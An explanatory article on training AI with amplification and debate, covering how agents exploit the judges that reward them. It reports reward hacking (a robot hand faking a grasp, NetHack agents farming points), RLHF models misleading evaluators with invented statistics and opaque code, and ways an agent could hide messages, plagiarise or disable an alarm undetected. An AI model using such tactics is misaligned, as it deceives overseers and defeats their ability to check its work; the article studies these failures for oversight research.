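# How AI agents learn to exploit their evaluators in amplification and debate

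## What are amplification and debate, and who does the judging?

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, and the next model learns from the result. In debate, two models argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner. Neither method requires anyone to know the right answer beforehand, which makes them attractive but also means that a wrong verdict can enter training without anyone noticing.

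### Rewarding work that nobody can check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some process gives it a score (the reward), and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In Go, the rules determine the score. Most useful tasks have no such rules, so developers rely on judgment instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their scores and scores outputs in their place during training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the judging. The evaluator is whoever or whatever decides the reward. Writers on amplification usually call it the overseer, and writers on debate call it the judge.

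The evaluator does not have to be able to do the work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing one. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take a computer exponentially long, but a proposed trip is quick to check.

Some tasks are also too hard for the evaluator to judge well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Human judgement of the designs may be far from the best possible, and waiting to see how a system performs yields new data only after ten years. Training the model on a more convenient measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, gives it an incentive to manipulate the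 users. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones. Researchers call the search for a solution scalable oversight, and most proposals use AI to help the evaluator.

### One cycle of amplification

The overseer splits the transport question into smaller ones: which design serves people better, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the current model answer these separately. The overseer weighs the answers against one another, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and writes an answer to the original question. The next model then learns to give that final answer without splitting the question. Since the new model is a little better than the old one, its copies make better helpers, and the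 cycle starts again with harder questions.

At first, the model answers at random and gives the overseer no useful help. It then learns the simple answers that the overseer can give alone, and builds from there. The method requires only that an overseer with several copies of the model does somewhat better than one copy alone. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a model to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and this imitation produces most of the training data.

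One of their test problems shows the mechanism in miniature. Take a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, written σ, and ask where item x ends up after many shuffles. The rule for splitting the question is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

which means that a model able to work out 8 shuffles can, if called twice, work out 16. The next model learns to do 16 in one step, and two calls to it give 32. On five toy problems of this sort, amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved ones. But a hand-written algorithm played the overseer throughout. The experiments therefore leave open whether people can split up real questions, and they could not have revealed much about how a model might exploit a person's weak spots.

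This version has no reward. The model imitates the combined answer, so *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls it imitative amplification. If the overseer accepts a bad answer from a helper and builds it into the final one, the next model copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications the overseer and its helpers would instead supply a reward for the next model to maximise. In that variant, a mistaken approval rewards the model, which gives it an incentive to produce whatever earned the approval.

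Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, is amplification of this rewarded kind, but the helpers assist the user in evaluating another agent's answer instead of answering pieces of the question. Suppose the user wants to train an agent to run experiments and write a research paper. An agent that the user has already trained on the easier job of reviewing checks whether the experiments were done properly and whether the paper reports them accurately. The user reads the review and gives a verdict, a reward model learns from such verdicts, and the paper-writing agent trains on the reward model's scores. That agent may in turn help to evaluate the next one. If the reviewing agent misses a botched experiment and the user approves the paper, the approval trains the reward model to give botched experiments a high score. Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors grow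 from one agent to the next.

### One debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Several recent experiments use an asymmetric version, in which a proposer gives and defends an answer and a critic assesses it.

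*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reproduces a debate of this form about a computer program. The program had to build a tree, a hierarchy of nodes under a single root, whose node sizes added up to a requested total. A node's size counts the node itself and every node below it. In a tree of n nodes, the root has size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has size at least 1, so the total must be at least 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected only totals below n. With three nodes, it would accept a request for 3 or 4, even though the lowest possible total is 5.

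The judge was a smaller model than the debaters. Without a critic, it reran the three examples from the problem statement, added a trivial case with two nodes, and passed the program, which failed six of ten hidden tests. When a critic pointed to the lower bound, the judge worked out the bound itself, made up a three-node test that neither debater had tried, and traced the program on it. The program built a tree with sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, although the requested total was less than 5. The dispute had narrowed from the whole program to this one sum, and the judge rejected the program.

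Nobody was training on these verdicts. If they had been used as rewards, then without the critic the judge would have rewarded the proposer for a broken program, making similar programs more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did use verdicts as rewards, on mathematics problems. Its judge model votes eight times on each debate, and the rewards are calculated from these votes without using the correct answer. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

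A wrong verdict in debate training therefore always rewards the wrong side. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances more harmful because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward from good work. That is true for the proposer, but when the critic is also being trained, the reward withheld from the proposer goes to the critic for a bad objection.

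### Why truth was supposed to win

Irving and colleagues based their original hope for debate on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend the whole story, while the opponent can choose its weakest point to attack. They compare debate to Go, where a novice can't judge a single move by a champion program but can watch a second copy of the program reply, follow the game to its end and count the score. If the claim holds, they hoped, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone).

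"AI Safety via Debate" included a small first test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels picked at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest player and a lying player each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest player on 88.9% of the images. Both players chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so honesty had an advantage even against a liar who could test lies on the judge in advance. The liar still won some of the time, and the players could reveal only real pixels, whereas a debate in words also allows false statements.

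The theoretical case is stronger, and it depends on stronger assumptions. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If a single agent may hand H a solution x to check, H can settle the problems in the class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the question becomes

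∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or in words, whether there is an opening statement x such that the judge still says yes to question q whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question, Irving and colleagues showed, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

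Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers. The proposer states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the half counts must also be false, and the critic points it out. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After a hundred rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. This process catches a proposer who gave a false total, while one who gave the true total can pass every check by answering truthfully.

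But the critic has to count the primes itself, or do something equally hard, to know which half is false. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge has limited power but never makes mistakes. Irving and colleagues acknowledged all this and presented the result as an analogy. Real debaters have limits, so a critic may be sure that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step.

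The theorem also falls short of a training method, because a winning strategy for the honest side can exist without training ever finding it, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also drop the assumption that the judge is never wrong, and show that on some problems a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes by the learner. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems that a learner can master with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but where k wrong verdicts force the learner to make at least on the order of d × k mistakes.

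### Debate in training and debate at answering time

Debate experiments are of two kinds. Debate training uses the judge's verdicts to update the debaters, so each win makes the winning behaviour more likely. The debates can stop after training, because their purpose is to produce a model whose first answer is good. In inference-time debate, fixed models argue, and the judge reads the transcript and labels an answer right or wrong. The verdict isn't used to train the debaters or the judge.

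Much of the published evidence is of the second, inference-time kind, including the program debate above and the large comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In that paper, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that the theory's guarantee of accurate supervision applies only once the debaters have converged in training on the judge's signal. Inference-time results may be a poor substitute for results from such debaters. A debater in training is rewarded each time it exploits a blind spot in the judge, so it learns to do it again, whereas an untrained debater finds the blind spot by luck and learns nothing from it.

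The judge has also changed since 2018. Irving and colleagues had a human in mind, though they suggested that a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates to save human time. In the 2026 experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the judge is a language model. The debaters become stronger than the judge as they train, but the judge is frozen, so it never learns from being fooled.

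### Consultancy

To test whether the opponent in a debate helps, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison without one, called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The experimenters choose which answer the consultant argues for, and half the time it is wrong. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single evaluator also faces a single expert that may be unreliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the position of anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer.

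Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. So they also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judges were just as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. If those verdicts were used as rewards, training would reward the consultant's wrong answers at the same rate as its right ones.

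## Why does training against a judge reward convincing mistakes?

Reinforcement learning uses only the score, so it rewards a wrong answer whose error the judge missed as much as a right answer with the same score. If a model occasionally gives a wrong answer that the judge prefers to the correct ones, training will make such answers more common. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone or know that a judge exists.

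### How a rare error takes over

The effect appears even without training. In a procedure called best-of-N, a model generates N answers, the judge scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. Because best-of-N and training both favour whatever the judge rates highly, researchers often use best-of-N in place of training, which takes more compute, including in experiments on debate.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a question are correct, and that the judge gives these a score of 0.8. Another 38% are plainly wrong and get 0.3. The remaining 2% are wrong but persuasive, and the judge gives them 0.95. Best-of-N then keeps a correct answer whenever the N answers include at least one correct one and no persuasive wrong one. The chance of drawing no persuasive wrong answer is 0.98ᴺ. That figure includes the cases in which all N answers are plainly wrong,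 which have a chance of 0.38ᴺ, so the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

0.98ᴺ − 0.38ᴺ.

The average score of the kept answer follows from the same probabilities.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the kept answer is correct | Average judge score of the kept answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.83 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises as the number of answers grows to four, mostly because the judge weeds out plain errors. With four answers, the chance that all of them are plainly wrong is only about 2%, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of including a persuasive wrong answer, which the judge then picks. With 26 or more answers, the judge's pick is less likely to be correct than an answer chosen at random. The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

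This judge does well on the usual tests. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, it scores the correct one higher 95% of the time, because 38 out of every 40 wrong answers are plainly wrong. The outcome is bad because the few persuasive wrong answers score higher than the correct ones. If the judge gave them 0.75 instead of 0.95, a correct answer would win whenever the sample contained one, and accuracy would be 1 − 0.4ᴺ, or 97% at N = 4 and practically 100% at N = 10. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of what happens when its scores are used to select or train a model.

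Training can go further than best-of-N because it changes how often the model produces each kind of answer. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to the power of its score, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The persuasive wrong answers start out thirty times rarer than the correct ones but gain on them by a factor of e^0.15, about 1.16, in every round. Accuracy reaches about 90% after six rounds, then falls to 49% after 23, when the persuasive answers have overtaken the correct ones, and to 7% after 40. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which in this simple model of training is equivalent to stopping after a certain number of rounds. That helps if they stop early enough, but they can't tell from the judge's score when that is.

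Training against a judge rewards convincing mistakes only if the same kind of answer fools the judge repeatedly. If a judge consistently favors confident statistics, for example, the model can learn to include them. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts in training, because no particular way of answering benefits from them. They can still distort best-of-N selection, since the highest of fifty scores is often high by luck.

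People usually call this an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that behaved in ways their makers had not expected, several of them cases of this law. In a 2021 contest, agents played NetHack, a dungeon game so hard to finish that a reward for finishing would almost never arrive. Developers commonly reward the game score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, making no progress towards the end of the game. The agents were maximising the feedback they got and, as Dharna and colleagues point out, did not know that anyone objected to this.

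### The hand in front of the camera

NetHack's score is a crude rule, and a person watching the game would have noticed the problem. But putting a person in charge of the reward is not enough, and a 2017 experiment that did so is now the standard illustration of why.

Researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The agent began with random movements. Human evaluators periodically compared two short video clips of its behaviour and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and the agent trained on a reward inferred from these choices. It learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from the evaluators' only viewing angle. This earned their approval just as a real grasp did, but required much less motor control.

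According to OpenAI's own account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the team addressed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. The repair was easy, but someone first had to discover that the hand was holding nothing. On the tasks that amplification and debate are meant for, nobody may be able to discover this kind of mistake.

### Do language models learn to mislead people?

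*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the same effect in language models. It distinguishes correctness, which developers want, from human approval, which is the verdict of a person with limited time, and distinguishes both from the training reward. If people are easily swayed by rhetoric, a reward model that imitates their verdicts may pick up the same weakness. A model that learns to exploit the reward model could then also persuade people without getting better at the task.

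Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages, from the QuALITY dataset, average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

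The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human verdicts on similar answers and arguments, the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the replies of two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This crude measure had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

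Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
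|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise means that the wrong outputs had become more convincing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not grown careless.

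The outputs changed in ways that fit these numbers. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often visibly flawed, for instance starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence looked authoritative. One evaluator agreed with an answer because of made-up economic statistics. The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their tests. Incorrect programs often passed all of the evaluators' tests, even though the model had never seen them. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the original model's program was the one that tended to fail the evaluator's first test.

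As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the convincing mistakes.

### What the failed replication changes

The reading results have not held up well. While trying to build on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traces this to the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the model received it. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question,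 the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the model had little chance of finding the right answer and the reward model could not have identified it, training could improve little besides how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed around 50%.

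They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test does not quite support that. When they kept the new model and prompt but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Yet the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The change of model or prompt must have mattered as well, which makes the result fragile.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases and capped programs at 384 tokens, which could by itself encourage dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

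The version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that cutting long inputs short is common when computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the original paper mentions neither choice, even though it presents its set-up as standard practice.

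The reading experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer who wanted accurate answers would not hide the text from both the model and its evaluator. It is better evidence about a narrower case, in which the evaluator cannot check the answer and the model cannot improve its score by being right. That case matters here because scalable oversight is supposed to address it. The programming result is stronger evidence, though it is based on ten students and one small model that is now old.

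The existence of the incentive is not in dispute either. Chandna and colleagues call it clearly real in theory and say that it has already misled people in production systems trained on users' feedback. Their successful run shows that the same training makes a model more truthful when telling the truth is feasible and the reward reflects it. Using AI judges does not avoid the problem, since Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learns to exploit such a judge's blind spots more easily than it learns to lead the judge to the true solution.

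### Which errors do judges make before anyone trains against them?

Training amplifies errors that a judge is already prone to, so it helps to know what mistakes judges make when they evaluate a model that hasn't been trained against them.

One common error is to trust the model. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up to check its answer.

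GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants ended up right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so hours of research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and again after the research. This happened even when the answer was wrong, although the research raised their confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

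The participants' explanations show how this happened. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and counted that as support. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." In these fields a layperson can easily miss a contradiction. The suggestions did little to help. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for the wrong answers thought only 39% would lead a non-expert towards the right one.

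A trusting judge rewards wrong answers nearly as much as right ones, whereas the judge in the best-of-N example favoured wrong answers. With so little difference in reward, training does little to remove the wrong answers. The better the model gets, the more sensible it is to trust it, and the less likely anyone is to catch its remaining errors.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that this kind of trust also explains an encouraging earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and credited this partly to strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on the factual questions, participants did best when they had not talked to the model at all, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter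 on average (4.5 turns against 5.6). Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would beat both the person and the model without any oversight. Harder questions tend to produce longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the model did harm. The pattern did not appear on the reading task, where participants had no time to read the whole story and could not have known the answers.

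In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues found that the model alone scored 75%, people who chatted with it 69%, and people who also read one argument for each answer 73%. So reading both sides at best brought people back to the model's level. The experiment did not test debates with several turns. Recchia, with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, has since studied debates without a fixed structure in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

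Full debates did help people identify true claims in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The topics were scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most laypeople, and about half of the judges started from a false belief, for example that no supersonic aircraft has ever existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim about the topic. The share of people who picked the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single consultant replaced the debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

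Debate can pull people away from a mistaken starting belief, but about 42% of the verdicts after a debate still went to the false side, and in training that side would have earned the reward. AI judges gained less from debate, and not consistently. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance.

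### When a few fact-checks make things worse

A judge that checks claims should be harder to fool than one that takes them on trust, but in debate the judge may rely on the critic's speech instead of checking. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of judge and debaters, and in two of them the judge checked far less itself after a critic had spoken. These judges summarised what the critic had said as if it were testimony. In both pairings, debate did not improve on consultancy.

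An experiment from April 2026 suggests that letting the judge check a few facts can be worse than letting it check none. The experiment used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the model Llama 3.3 70B each argued for one answer and could read the description. The judge was either a third copy or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. It read only the debate, but it could ask a limited number of questions of an "oracle", another copy of the large model that had the description. Each question had to ask whether the description supported a certain statement, and the oracle could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

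| Checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0% | not tested |

For the larger judge, two checks raised the dishonest side's wins from 6 to 30 out of 318 debates. With twenty checks, the dishonest side won none of 39 debates. That sample is too small to show whether twenty checks are better than none. If the true rate were still 1.9%, as with no checks, the dishonest side would win none of 39 debates almost half the time.

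The experimenter read the transcripts of debates that the judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes. About 60% of the larger judge's new errors began when the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the Directorate had paid, but not whether there had been a dispute. The oracle should have replied "not addressed" but replied "no", which undermined the honest debater's case. These errors are mainly the oracle's fault, and a better oracle would probably prevent many of them.

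The other cause accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors. The judge picked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. One question, for example, was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's. A debater arguing for "weakened", the wrong answer, could point out that the country had lost its supply of tin. Even if the oracle confirmed this, that would not settle the question, because the country began smelting iron and was soon producing more iron than it had ever produced bronze.

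The oracle's reply is already correct, so a more accurate oracle would not solve this problem. The judge has to ask better questions and draw better conclusions from the answers, and the larger judge made this mistake less often. The experiment took place only at inference time, but if the verdicts had been used as rewards, training would have favoured debaters who filled their speeches with irrelevant facts that were easy to confirm.

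## What can go wrong when an AI helps to oversee its successor?

Amplification is meant to protect a weak evaluator by giving it better help. A person working with several copies of the current model should be more capable than the next model, and so should catch its mistakes. Most of the reasons to doubt this are arguments rather than observations of trained systems. When Christiano and Amodei announced amplification on OpenAI's website, they wrote that they had explored it only in a preliminary way.

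### Why a more capable overseer can miss plagiarism

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the first papers on amplification and debate, described the informed oversight problem. In his example, an agent has to write an original critical essay and can use a large library. The agent takes its argument from an obscure book and rewords it. The overseer may be a better critic and writer than the agent, but it hasn't read that book and can't search the whole library each time it gives a reward. The copied essay therefore earns as much reward as an original one of the same quality. Copying a good argument is usually easier than inventing one, so training is likely to favour plagiarism.

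The agent knows where the essay's argument came from, and the essay's value depends on that source. Amplification makes the overseer more capable in general, but it doesn't guarantee that the overseer knows the source.

Some flaws are also much easier to create than to find. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent that hides a secret message in a picture of a cat. The agent knows the code it used, but the overseer would have to guess it. If the overseer can't tell which pictures contain messages, it has to give them all the same score, so the agent has no reason to leave the message out.

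Arbital's clearest example uses a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants a string of bits that is not the function's output for any short input beginning with 111. An agent can quickly break this rule by choosing such an input and submitting the output, which looks random. Even a far more capable overseer could not work backwards to the input.

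A comment on the Arbital entry points out that the problem would be easy if the overseer wanted strings that do come from such inputs, because the agent could reveal the input as proof. When those strings are forbidden, the input is a short proof of guilt, but the guilty agent holds it, and there is no short proof of innocence. Plagiarism is similar, because the source book immediately proves that an essay was copied, but nothing comparably short proves that an essay is original.

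### Looking inside, punishing harder, and refusing to trust

Letting the overseer see how the agent reached its answer can help it detect copying, but not always. If the agent looks up books as it writes, the overseer can use a record of the books it opened to search those few instead of a whole library. But if the agent memorised a book during earlier training, the book won't appear in the record, and the overseer would have to interpret the model's internal numbers. Training can also reinforce copying that the agent never planned, so an overseer who searches the agent's reasoning for a plan to cheat may find none.

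The overseer could also give the agent a bonus for informative explanations, as Christiano suggested. Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's opinion of the action, which gives the agent a reason to withhold it. For example, an agent that admits to copying gains the bonus but loses the reward for originality. A large enough bonus would outweigh that loss, but it would also encourage the agent to choose actions because there is a lot to reveal about them.

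Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes random checks with very large penalties. Suppose that the library holds 100,000 books and the overseer compares each essay with 100 of them, chosen at random. The chance p of finding the source of a copied essay is then 1 in 1,000. If an undetected copy earns a reward of 1 and a detected copy costs a penalty F, copying earns on average

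(1 − p) − pF.

With a penalty of 10, copying still earns 0.989. With a penalty of 1/p, or 1,000, it earns −0.001 and is no longer worthwhile. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who recommended in 1789 that punishments be heavier when they are less certain.

This deters an agent that can do the calculation, but an agent that learns only from its own rewards has to receive the penalty before it can learn to avoid it. It has an even chance of copying nearly 700 essays before the overseer first catches it, and until then every copied essay reinforces copying. Because the penalty is so rare and so large, the agent would need roughly 100,000 copied essays to estimate the average reward for copying to within 0.1.

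The penalties also have side effects. An agent trying not to repeat someone by accident would write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, about whom much has been written, even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. Saunders also expects an uncertain agent to prefer actions whose faults, if any, are hardest to detect. To set the penalty, the overseer must estimate p, the probability of detecting a trick. If the estimate is too low, the penalty still deters tricks but makes the agent more cautious. If no check the overseer could make would detect a trick, p is zero and no penalty can deter it.

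The overseer could instead refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand. This closes the loophole but reduces performance. Christiano gives the example of an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. Rejecting every such design means giving up the use of whatever the AI knows that its overseer doesn't. Another round of amplification might produce an overseer who can follow the argument, but by then the newer agent may have ideas that are even harder to follow.

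Judging the agent by results would recover some of the lost performance. For example, if an agent defends a computer network, the overseer can reward it whenever the network seems to have escaped attack, without understanding how the defence works. But disabling the alarm earns this reward as reliably as stopping the attackers, so the original problem returns. I think this is the hardest part of informed oversight, because the more the overseer relies on the agent's superior knowledge, the more room it leaves for hidden faults.

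The problem is worst when the verdict is used as a reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a model's incentive to exploit its helper models as high in recursive reward modelling and debate, and as low when the model learns by imitation. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but an example shows the reasoning. An agent that writes research papers might discover that the reviewing agent accepts any experiment whose write-up mentions a control group. If the agent is rewarded for acceptance, it learns to mention a control group whether or not there was one, whereas an agent trained to imitate gains nothing from the discovery.

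Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes how to look for the problem in a neural network. An agent would alter some data to conceal a sensitive fact from an overseer while keeping the fact readable for itself. Saunders predicted, but did not show, that the agent would find an encoding that it could read and the overseer couldn't.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

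Amplification can also fail through ordinary mistakes, because each answer depends on many others. Suppose an overseer splits a question into fifty subquestions, the helpers answer each one correctly 99% of the time, and a single wrong answer makes the final result wrong. The chance that all fifty answers are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the next model learns to reproduce these results, and its copies then help with another question split into fifty parts, the chance of a correct result is 0.61⁵⁰, or practically zero.

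Christiano's term for the countermeasure is reliability amplification, which means combining several copies of a model into a system that fails less often than any one of them. The simplest way is a majority vote. If three copies answer each subquestion and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

All fifty majorities are then right about 98.5% of the time, which is far better than 61% but slightly worse than the 99% at the start of the round. The loss grows if the process repeats.

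| Round | One answer per subquestion | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 61% | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 96.8% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | practically 0% | 86.0% | over 99.99% |
| 4 | practically 0% | 6.5% | over 99.99% |

With three votes on each of the 50 subquestions, an error rate of ε becomes roughly 50 × 3ε², or 150ε², after one round. This is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/150, about 0.67%. A model that starts at 1% gets worse, slowly at first and then very fast, while one that starts at 0.5% improves every round. Five votes are enough for the 1% model to improve too, but they require 250 answers per question instead of 50. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since an overseer may notice that two answers conflict, and a good decomposition can tolerate one wrong part.

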